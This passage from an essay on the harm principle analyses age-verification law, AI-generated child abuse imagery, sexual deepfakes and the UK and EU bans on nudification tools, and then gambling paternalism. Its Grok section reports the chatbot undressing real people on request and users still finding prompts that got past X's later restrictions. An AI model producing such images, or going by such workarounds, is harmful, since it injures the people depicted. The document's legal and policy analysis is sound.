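Children need a different rule, because the harm principle never prevented the state from protecting them. It is hard to keep them away from online pornography without keeping adults away too, because a website can't look at a customer's face as a shop assistant can.

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or transaction records to check. A site that breaks the law may have to pay up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the material. Pornography companies challenged the law, arguing that it burdened adults' freedom of speech.

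In such a challenge, American courts first choose how closely to examine the law, and that choice often decides the case. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes the levels of scrutiny they choose from.

| Level | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest |
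| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech regardless of its content, or only as a side effect | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity or fraud | Some conceivable set of facts would make the law reasonable |

Obscenity has a narrow meaning here. A work is obscene if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most pornography is lawful for adults, but a state may treat some of it as obscene for children.

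Each of the three courts that heard the Texas case applied a different level of scrutiny. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filters instead. An appeals court asked only whether the law had a rational basis, and let it stand. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep children from seeing pornography must include the power to require proof of age, so any burden on adults was a side effect. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law required strict scrutiny because it burdens speech that adults have a right to see, and does so because of the speech's content, as Howe reports in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (2025). But she added that such a law "might well pass" even that test, according to Ballotpedia's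 *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

Age checks resemble Mill's rule that a person buying poison should give a name and address, since in both cases an adult can still get the product after a small inconvenience. But people have more reason to fear a leaked list of pornography viewers than one of rat poison buyers. Texas forbids sites to keep the identifying information, and the fairness of the scheme depends heavily on whether the sites obey.

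The ruling will not justify every age check on the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Constitutional Law Leading Case* argues that the judges departed from clear precedent, but that the effect is limited because no other kind of content is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article by one of the lawyers who lost the case, takes a similar view. A state that wants to require age checks for chatbots that do not produce sexual material will need another argument.

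### Images that depict no real person

A wholly synthetic image is made by AI and depicts no real person. When such an image is pornographic and shows adults, the argument for a ban is weaker than it is for ordinary pornography, because there was no performer who could be coerced or hurt. Critics can still argue that it affects how viewers treat women, but the Williams Committee found that claim unproven.

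Synthetic images of child abuse are a much harder case. Almost everyone finds them repugnant, but the usual reason for banning child abuse material is that its makers abused a child. The Williams Committee's proposed ban depended on injury to performers or the exploitation of children, so it would not obviously have covered these images.

American law developed around the same reason. In 1969 the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* that a state may not punish people merely for keeping obscene material at home. It later allowed states to ban the sale of sexual images of real children, and in 1990 it allowed them to ban possessing such images at home. Making the images involves abuse, their circulation prolongs the victim's injury, and buyers create a market for more.

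In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-made images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). MTSU's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* explains that the banned images were neither obscene nor records of a real child's abuse, so neither established ground for a ban applied. The decision left in place a separate ban on altering innocent photographs of real children. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist.

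Prosecutors now use the 2003 law against people who make such images with AI. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), they allege that Steven Anderegg made hundreds of realistic images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop. He also allegedly sent some to a minor on Instagram. The government concedes that the charged images depict no actual child. Anderegg was charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place. On 25 August 2026 the appeals court, the same one that had rejected the Indianapolis ordinance, upheld the dismissal. It held that *Stanley* protects possession at home and that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception.

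In 2025 another appeals court rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. It held that the constitution does not protect obscene images even if the children are fictional, according to CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. A person may therefore have a right to keep an image at home even though receiving it is a crime. The Anderegg ruling leaves open whether the state may punish someone who makes such images at home and never shows them to anyone. In 1969 few people could make their own films, but a person with an image generator can now make and keep such images alone.

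Two of the three appeal judges wrote separately that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court, and commentators have also asked for it. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the scale of AI production is reason enough to reconsider the 2002 decision. In November, Calvert (2026) repeated the call for clarification in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

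### Can there be a ban without a depicted victim?

One argument for a ban concerns the data used to train image generators. Researchers found hundreds of real abuse images in a major training dataset. The judges who wrote separately in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) noted that demand for synthetic images might therefore increase demand for real ones to train on. This is harm in the full sense, because the real images show actual children who have not agreed to any further use of them. It justifies a ban on training with such material, and probably on supplying models that developers have knowingly trained with it. It is a weaker reason to punish someone for an image from a model whose training data contained no such material.

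Synthetic images may also make it harder to find real victims. Investigators may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, and abusers may disguise real photographs as AI images. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* mentions more than 182,000 actionable reports linked to generative AI. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, saying that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas warned that the Court might have to reconsider if technology made it impossible to prove that a child was real.

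This is the strongest argument for banning possession. It resembles the case for banning harmless trespass, since one synthetic image may injure nobody while a great many of them protect abusers. But a ban would help prosecutors more than investigators, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the child was real, while investigators would still have to find out in case a real child needs help. Investigators would gain only if the ban reduced the number of synthetic images, and nobody has yet shown how much it would.

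The government's arguments about users are less persuasive. Abusers do show such images to children to groom them, but the law can punish that act directly, and Anderegg still faces a charge of sending images to a minor. The government also argued that the images make abuse seem normal to viewers, but the appeal judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. The United States Sentencing Commission reported in 2012 that most studies do not show that viewing child pornography causes people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. In its 2021 study, nearly 44% of possession offenders had engaged in other aggravating conduct, but that figure does not establish which behaviour led to which. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger and more direct connection with abuse, but the appeal judges said the government had merely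 repeated its old arguments.

The last argument is that these images are simply evil. Devlin's twelve random jurors would very likely agree, and American obscenity law already relies on something similar, since its test refers to community standards and patent offensiveness but not to harm. If the model's training data were clean, investigators could easily recognise synthetic images, and research showed no effect on users, anyone who still wanted to punish private possession would be a legal moralist about this case. Legal moralists may be right, but they need to explain why the same reasoning would not permit bans on other private fantasies that most people find disgusting.

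## Sexual deepfakes of real people: consent, making and sharing

A sexual deepfake shows a real person whom acquaintances can recognise, unlike the images in the Anderegg case, which showed nobody who exists. This makes the harm much easier to identify. Suppose a man makes a realistic nude of a colleague without her consent and sends it round the office. He has no right to do this, and it damages her reputation, her privacy and her ability to work with these people. The act therefore meets both halves of Feinberg's definition of harm, and showing this requires no theory about how pornography affects viewers. The damage is also hard to undo, because everyone who receives the picture can keep a copy.

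A ban takes very little away from the man, who can still look at lawful pornography, generate images that don't depict a real person, or ask a willing partner to pose. By Feinberg's maxims, conduct that risks grave harm and has so little value is the easiest kind to justify forbidding. This practice has the clearest case for a ban of any in the debate about AI.

### How common it is and what it does to people

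Shultz acknowledges in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that nobody can properly estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts disclose more. Researchers therefore look for publicly available evidence. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or candid images of women in public life. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

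However, "associated with" is a broad category. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated sexual image of themselves online at the time, which is about 3% of the women. Twenty-two names appeared on gateway pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. In 37 cases the audit found leftover search results that may never have led to a picture. Some members fall into several of these groups. The audit could also have missed many cases, because a search engine cannot find pictures that people send each other privately, as pupils often do.

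*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'*, by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, cites a UNICEF study in 11 countries that found at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. Shultz repeats a widely cited estimate that 99% of deepfake pornography videos show women. Many nudification tools do not work on pictures of men.

AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* uses 25 victims' accounts to describe the effects of sexual deepfakes. Whenever Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro, enters a lift full of men, she wonders whether they have seen the fake nudes of her and whether one of the men made them. The police told her, in effect, that she was overreacting because the photos were fake. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, had to move house after an ex-girlfriend sent fake nudes to Annie's family. The pictures spread online, and the original photographs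 showed enough of the neighbourhood to give away her address. All the sex workers interviewed lost income because they became afraid to advertise.

Twenty-five accounts cannot show how often such things happen, and people who talk to a reporter have probably suffered more than most victims. But the accounts show why it is a mistake to dismiss the harm because the picture is false. Julie's fear would make sense even if every man in the lift knew the body was computer-generated. Heinz and Batista Cabanas also mention research linking threats to publish sexual material with higher odds of suicide attempts and self-harm.

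### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social media service X released a picture-editing feature in its chatbot, Grok. Users could tell Grok to undress the woman in a photograph and share the result directly on X. By early January, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas. That was the rate at one point in time, and "sexualised" is a broad term, since many of the pictures showed women in bikinis.

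Users altered pictures of people including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Musk had Grok put him in a bikini too, apparently to suggest that it was all a joke, but unlike Busch, he chose to have his picture altered.

X at first blamed users for what they had asked Grok to do, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. It later limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, though users still found prompts that worked. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. British ministers already faced complaints that they had left a new offence of making sexual deepfakes unused since the previous summer. The Grok controversy prompted them to bring it into force, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*.

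IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymous accounts, dependence on platforms for data and national borders have hindered British prosecutions over Grok images.

The episode also showed that a law covering only purpose-built nudification tools would not apply to a general chatbot like Grok. X did not sell Grok as a way to undress people, but a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat told AlgorithmWatch that it had become the most popular nudification service in the world.

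### The pervert's dilemma

So far, the pictures have been ones that other people see. The philosopher Carl Öhman asks what is wrong with a picture that nobody except its maker will ever see. His "pervert's dilemma" consists of three claims, each of which seems plausible, although they cannot all be true:

1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
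3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman imagines a man who makes a deepfake of a woman under conditions that prevent anyone else from getting hold of it and rule out any effect on her wellbeing or reputation. The example is meant to make it plausible that this is morally no different from picturing the same scene in his head. Most people still feel that he has done something wrong, but it is hard to say what.

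One way to resolve this is to accept that he has done nothing wrong. FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws* leans towards this view and defends the value of sexual fantasy, including fantasies that people turn into pictures. It cites the psychologist David Ley, who finds that men who make fake pornography act more from loss, shame, hope and fantasy than from hatred of women. AlgorithmWatch reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most makers want to humiliate someone or take revenge. Both may be right about the people they know of, because a psychologist meets men who are troubled by what they do in private, while a reporter hears from women who have found out about the pictures.

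Few people would resolve the dilemma by condemning sexual fantasies, since nobody can ask permission for a thought. Most replies therefore look for a difference between a fantasy and a deepfake.

The simplest difference between a deepfake and a private fantasy is that a file can leak. A flatmate may borrow the man's phone, or a thief may take his laptop. If he used an online service, the company received the woman's photograph and may have kept the result. Öhman's imaginary case excludes all this, so leakage cannot explain why the man would be wrong even there. But legislators write laws for real cases, and a general rule can be justified even if some of the acts it forbids hurt nobody, as with the man who naps harmlessly in a stranger's bed. The risk of a leak can justify a criminal offence because the harm is grave, the maker cannot reliably prevent it, and he gives up little by keeping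 the fantasy in his head.

Another answer is that the man has used something that belongs to her. A deepfake turns her photograph into what looks like a record of her body, whereas a fantasy draws on his memory. If people have a right to decide whether anyone may make realistic sexual pictures of them, he has violated that right even if she never finds out. The law already protects people from some wrongs they never discover. A landlord who secretly films a tenant in the shower deserves punishment even if he never shows the film to anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the landlord learns what the tenant's body looks like, while the man with the deepfake doesn't learn what the woman's body looks like.

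The right would also have to be narrow, because a right against every sexual depiction would forbid an erotic story about a film star or a rude cartoon of a president. A right limited to realistic images can justify a criminal offence, although people who doubt that an undiscovered picture harms anyone will also want the justification to include the risk that it leaks.

A third reply is that he treats her as an object for his use. That may well be true, but it's also true of many fantasies. If objectification is enough to make the picture wrong, it makes the fantasy wrong too, and the dilemma remains. At most, it gives his friends a reason to think less of him if he tells them that he makes these pictures.

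Öhman's own solution is to judge the practice as a whole. A single deepfake that nobody else sees may be no worse than a daydream. But deepfake pornography is overwhelmingly made from women's faces without their permission, and Öhman thinks its role in keeping women unequal makes it wrong to take part. This explains why people object even when they cannot point to an injury. It is a weak reason to punish an individual, because the man's hidden picture adds nothing that anyone else can see, and the same reasoning would support bans on much ordinary pornography. The argument better supports disapproving of the practice and regulating the companies that sell it to millions of people.

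Criminalising the private making of sexual deepfakes can therefore be justified by the risk that the images will leak and, more controversially, by a person's right over realistic sexual images of themselves. Either way, making should carry a lighter penalty than sharing, because the worst harm has not yet happened. Police will rarely learn of an image that stays on one phone, so most of the makers they catch will probably be those whose images have already leaked or been shared.

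### Sharing, making and supplying the tool

Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have chosen different points at which to intervene.

| Law | What it forbids | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent | Up to 2 years in prison, or 3 if the person is a minor | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | A platform's failure to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalties | May 2026 |
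| England and Wales, sharing | Sharing an intimate image, real or fake, without consent | Up to 2 years in prison | January 2024 |
| England and Wales, making | Making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Penalties include an unlimited fine | 6 February 2026 |
| England and Wales, tools | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | Up to 3 years in prison | 29 June 2026 |
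| EU AI Act | Supplying AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, and using them for that purpose | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers publishing sexual deepfakes but not making them privately. For an image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. A victim mainly wants the image taken down, which the Act's removal rule can achieve and a prosecution cannot, but she has to find the image and report it first. Platforms can be penalized for leaving an image up but not for removing a lawful one in good faith, so they have a reason to delete almost anything that people report.

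British law applies even before a fake is shared. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to request one. Older law on indecent photographs already covered children. An early draft, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* reproduces, would have required prosecutors to prove that the maker wanted to cause distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Parliament dropped that requirement, so the case now depends on consent, according to BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on 'Deepfakes' Creation*.

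The change makes sense because, under the draft, a boy who said he only wanted to make his friends laugh might have escaped liability, although the girl in the picture would be no better off. Both versions cover the man in Öhman's example, since he acts for sexual gratification and without consent.

Requesting a sexual deepfake is a crime even if nobody makes it, as DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage* points out. Asking is one step further from harm than making the image, but it still carries risks for the person depicted. A man who asks a stranger in an online forum to make a nude image of his neighbour has given her photograph to someone he can't control. If the stranger agrees, at least two people will have the fake image.

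Britain's ban on tools, which ministers were still planning in early 2026, is now law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating fake intimate images. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government was targeting the people and companies who profit from the tools rather than users. They intended the offence to cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, even those that people use with consent. A supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Directors who consent to the offence or connive at it are liable along with their company.

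The Act treats tools for making child abuse images more severely than tools for making nude images of adults. Merely possessing one is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The difference is justified because these tools have no lawful use outside police work and safety testing, while consenting adults can have a lawful use for tools that make nude images of adults. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and block re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

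Some evidence suggests that explicit laws discourage sexual deepfakes. Shultz searched two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. In preliminary results, legislators were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against such images, though Shultz calls the apparent deterrent effect mild. The result is encouraging but does not establish that the laws caused the difference. Eight countries is a very small sample, and those with such laws may differ in other ways, such as how famous their politicians are abroad or what language the sites use.

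### The EU ban of December 2026

The European ban came about quickly. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained nothing on the subject, but member states and the European Parliament both added a ban in the spring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the work, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding a picture, and that "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

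The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must be for that generation or manipulation. A woman who sells nude photographs of herself has therefore not consented to anyone generating more.

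Each part of this wording keeps something lawful. "Identifiable" excludes images of people who do not exist, and "realistic" excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies, though a believable face or body in an absurd setting still counts. The consent requirement keeps medical imaging and virtual fitting rooms lawful. A person may also brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity.

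The limits also leave out some harmful images. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, note that many of the Grok pictures of women in bikinis would not fall under such a ban. A wider ban would be hard to draft because it would have to distinguish a picture meant to degrade a woman from an ordinary holiday advertisement. Social disapproval and platform rules are better suited to images in between, though a woman who receives hundreds of them may have a good claim under harassment law.

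Point (bb) covers child abuse material separately, including wholly synthetic material, and has no consent test because a child cannot consent. It exempts work that national law permits, such as criminal investigations or tests of whether a model will produce such images.

A provider violates either point if it intends its system to produce these images. It also does so if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore apply to a general chatbot like Grok as well as to an app like ClothOff, but it doesn't cover every system that could produce such images.

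A business or other organisation using an AI system breaks the rule only if it intends to make the forbidden material. The AI Act does not generally cover purely personal uses of AI, so a boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home is subject to national criminal law instead. From 2027 an EU directive will require every member state to punish people who make such images and then make them accessible to the public. Making them privately will still be lawful in any country that has not forbidden it, so EU law, unlike British law, does not settle the question Öhman raised.

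The fines are the same as for any other breach of Article 5. For large companies the cap is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized ones it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would thus face a fine of at most €70,000. That is small for a product whose sole purpose is abuse, so removing the tool from the market will often matter more than the fine.

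National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

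### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Seck and Maier, who work on digital rights at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, supported a ban but criticised the drafts of March 2026. No safeguard can stop every forbidden image, so the law has to tolerate some failures, but the drafts gave little detail about what level of failure is acceptable. Providers could interpret "effective" differently, so a cautious company might block lawful pictures while another might do very little and hope the regulator accepts that.

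The final text partly addresses this criticism. Its preamble lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering users' requests and the model's output, and acting on reports of abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. A fixed list of compulsory filters would be clearer, but users would soon learn to get round it, and a company could install every filter on the list and still supply a generator that undresses people. Safety law often uses open standards of this kind for products that change quickly. The uncertainty doesn't protect a company that intends its app to undress people without consent, because that company breaks the rule whatever filters it adds.

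This reply leaves open how many failures are too many. The preamble gives no acceptable failure rate, so if a tester tries a thousand known tricks on an image generator and five work, the company cannot tell whether it has complied. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing standard tests and the failure rates they will accept. Seck and Maier similarly proposed that providers explain how their safeguards work in enough detail for independent experts to check them.

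Consent is also difficult to verify. A service for sexual images of consenting adults must be able to show that the person depicted agreed. The obvious way to do this is to collect identity documents, but that would create a list that sex workers in particular have good reason to fear. Requiring proof is still worthwhile, because otherwise any nudification site could ask the customer to tick a box saying that the woman had agreed. But the requirement will protect the people depicted only if the service can confirm consent without keeping their names.

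The safeguard rule also has to deal with open-weight models. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch warned that an overly broad ban could catch open-source developers who had taken proper precautions. The final text allows for this by considering how a developer releases its system when judging corrective measures, and by excluding misuse that requires significant technical modification. Shultz and colleagues worry instead that the rules will cover too little, and want them to include misuse of open-weight models and the gateway pages that advertise nudification tools. The text is fair to the original developer, who is not responsible for misuse that requires someone else to retrain the model. Anyone who retrains it for that purpose and offers the result to others is supplying a system intended for abuse, and is fully subject to the ban.

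## Gambling and harm to oneself

A sexual deepfake harms someone who never agreed to it. A man who loses his savings on a betting app placed every bet himself, so the harm principle seems to give the state no reason to stop him. His losses may leave his children in need. Mill thought the law should then make him support them, as it should any parent who neglects their children, but otherwise leave his gambling alone.

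A ban on gambling therefore usually relies on paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides voluntary choices for the chooser's own good. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, so he needed a way to tell which choices are voluntary.

### When a choice is voluntary enough

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and acts without pressure or compulsion. False information, excitement, drink, neurosis or immaturity makes a choice less voluntary. Few choices fully meet this standard, so voluntariness is a matter of degree.

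He started from Mill's example of a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If the official has no time to warn the man, he may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Once the man knows the danger, the decision is his, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Feinberg then imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes that the drug is safe, the state may back the doctor's refusal, because the patient has not chosen to be harmed. If he says he wants the harm, his request is so odd that the state may presume his judgement is impaired and stop him while it investigates, but it must give him a chance to prove otherwise. The hard case is a patient who understands the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria and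 then a painful death, the state may again presume that he is not thinking clearly. But if the danger is like that of smoking, which many sane people accept, the state may warn him constantly and perhaps tax the drug, but may not ban it.

Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that in Feinberg's later work, the larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before the law has to respect it. By this standard, a $5 bet on Saturday's match needs hardly any reflection, but a bet of a month's rent at three in the morning, after a run of losses, needs more than the bettor is probably capable of at the time.

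Arneson thinks that Feinberg was still wrong to reject hard paternalism altogether. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts and a theocracy that dictates how everyone must live both override people's choices for their own good, but the seat belt law takes away very little control over their lives. If the harm is enormous and the interference slight, Arneson sees no reason always to defer to a person's choice. This is a good objection, and it could justify a limit on losses even for gamblers who know exactly what they are doing. It gives weaker support to a complete ban on betting, because a ban is a serious interference for someone who enjoys it.

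### Mill's gambling house

Mill could not decide whether the law may stop someone from keeping a gambling house. In the keeper's favour, he argued that whatever people may do, others may advise them to do, and being paid for the advice does not make it a crime. Against the keeper, he argued that such advice is never impartial. The state cannot be certain that gambling is bad for the gambler, but it may treat the question as open. People lose nothing of value by deciding for themselves, without pressure from someone who profits if they gamble. If public gambling houses were banned, people could still gamble at home or in a members' club. The public houses would survive in secret, but only people who looked for them would find them, and Mill thought society should aim for no more than that.

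Mill found "considerable force" in the case against the gambling-house keeper. Tunick concludes in *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech* that Mill was prepared to consider restricting persuasion that harms nobody if it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves.

Mill was more definite about alcohol. He opposed a ban on sales because drinkers need sellers. But sellers profit from drunkenness, and he called that interest "a real evil" and said it justified restrictions that would otherwise violate liberty. A betting app resembles both the gambling house and the pub. It promotes gambling for profit, but people can't easily bet online without a company to take the bet, so banning the company would also stop its customers from betting. Mill's distinction between user and seller is therefore more useful for regulating how betting companies advertise and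 design their products than for closing them down.

The same separation matters for AI products because the developer of an online service still controls it while people use it. An adult who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is in the gambler's position, and a company that earns more the longer he talks resembles the gambling house keeper. The law can leave him alone and still forbid the company to use certain methods to keep him talking, much as the EU's ban on manipulative AI binds companies and not the people they manipulate. This approach does not work when he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because no seller is profiting from his habit.

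### Lehman's case for prohibition

Charles Fain Lehman, a fellow at the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, wants the state to go further. *The Case for Prohibiting Vice* (Lehman 2026) defines vices as addictive products, including drugs, pornography and gambling. He argues that disputes about harm cannot settle what to do about them. In his view, the state may curb these products even when the expected harm does not appear, because they undermine rational choice and sellers profit from this.

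Lehman's first premise is essentially Harcourt's point that the harm principle cannot determine which side's harms are greater. There is no formula for weighing arrests under a marijuana ban against car crashes under legal sale, but evidence can still narrow the dispute. Even people who disagree about the value of gambling would probably respond differently to a 50% rise in bankruptcies than to a 1% rise. Lehman cites a rise of 25% to 30%. His own approach also requires comparing harms. Some people play video games compulsively too, so he needs a reason to treat a casino more severely than a games company.

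The premise about rational choice has better support. Many people would take $1,000 today over $1,075 in a week. But many of them would wait the extra week if the choice were between $1,000 in 227 days and $1,075 in 234 days. On day 227, they would presumably change their minds and take the $1,000. Leitzel (2005), in *From Harm to Robustness*, uses this example to explain how someone can sincerely plan not to indulge and then do so when the time comes. Lehman adds that a person may choose the first bet sensibly but then fall into a kind of trance and keep betting. Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to think covers that case.

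Even so, these failures affect some people at some times. Leitzel cites an estimate that about 1.2% of American adults were pathological gamblers, although the vast majority of adults had gambled. That estimate predates betting by phone, and the share may well be higher now. The same impatience also makes people save too little and shop too much, so it is not unique to vice. Not every bet is voluntary, then, but this does not show that the typical bettor is unable to choose.

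The betting company PointsBet made 70% of its 2019 profits from 0.5% of its customers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*. That is one company in one year, and Daily Citizen belongs to a group that campaigns against gambling. But *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in household transactions. The third of bettors who deposited most paid in an average of $299 a quarter, compared with $1.39 for the third who deposited least. The two groups had broadly similar incomes, so wealth probably doesn't explain the difference. Betting companies depend on a minority of customers and have a strong interest in keeping them. These figures don't measure how many of those customers have lost control.

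These two premises justify restricting sellers and helping people who struggle to stop, but not stopping someone who bets $20 at weekends and can afford it. For that, Lehman has to argue further that a republic needs citizens who can govern themselves and that addiction makes them less able to. But a person who watches television every evening may be no better a citizen than the weekend bettor. Lehman denies reviving legal moralism, since he does not want to ban things merely for being wrong. Yet R. R. Reno, a sympathetic reader, concludes in First Things' *Combating Vice* that a good society "discourages vice because it is vicious". Without the evidence about addiction and sellers, the argument seems to have no other basis.

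### Leitzel's robustness principle

Leitzel agrees that many choices about vice are less than rational, but draws a different conclusion. Under his robustness principle, rules on addictive products should work "pretty well" whether every adult is completely rational or many people often are not. He arrived at it through Mill's rules for selling poison, which put little burden on honest buyers. Legislators cannot tell which bets people have thought through, so they should look for rules that help people with poor self-control without burdening others much.

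Leitzel tests the principle on heroin. An adult might have to order it three days in advance and could cancel at any time before collecting it. Someone who had decided to use heroin would plan ahead, while someone with a sudden craving would have three days to reconsider. The state could also require buyers to pass a test on the risks, cap their monthly purchases, ban advertising and let them bar themselves from buying for a day or a week. The principle rules out both a ban on adult use, which would fail rational users completely, and unrestricted sale, which would fail everyone else.

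Leitzel's principle is hard to apply because "pretty well" has no agreed measure. Suppose a product ruins one user in five and gives the other four only mild amusement. The principle would protect that amusement, and Arneson could fairly ask why. The principle is convincing when a light restriction provides most of the protection that a ban would, and betting may well be such a case.

### What followed legal sports betting in the United States

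A federal law kept betting on single games illegal outside Nevada until the Supreme Court struck it down in May 2018. States then began to legalise betting at different times. According to Baker and colleagues, Americans' monthly bets grew from an average of $1.1 billion in 2019 to $14 billion in January 2024. A 2025 survey cited by Fortune (2026) found that 22% of Americans, and nearly half of men aged 18 to 49, had an account with an online betting company.

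States legalised betting on different dates, which helps economists to estimate the effects. They compare how people's finances changed in a state after it legalised betting with how they changed over the same period in states where it was still illegal. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that finances in both groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Baker and colleagues studied the bank and card transactions of about 230,000 households. After a state legalised online betting, the average household, including those that never bet, deposited about $25 more a quarter with betting companies. Net investment, mainly in shares and funds, fell by $53 a quarter, or about 14%. Credit card debt rose by about $368 more among households with little financial slack than among other households.

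The fall in investment is puzzling because it is twice the rise in deposits. Households also spent more on restaurants and cable television, which may explain part of the gap. In a second analysis, the economists used the probable sex of the account holder to isolate the effect of betting, since most bettors are men, and found that each dollar deposited reduced investment by just under a dollar. This estimate is easier to believe, and it suggests that people bet with money they would have saved rather than money they would have spent on entertainment. The finding on card debt is weaker because the economists had card balances for only about 15% of the households. The abstract of the 2026 version by Baker and colleagues still includes the fall in saving but no longer mentions card debt.

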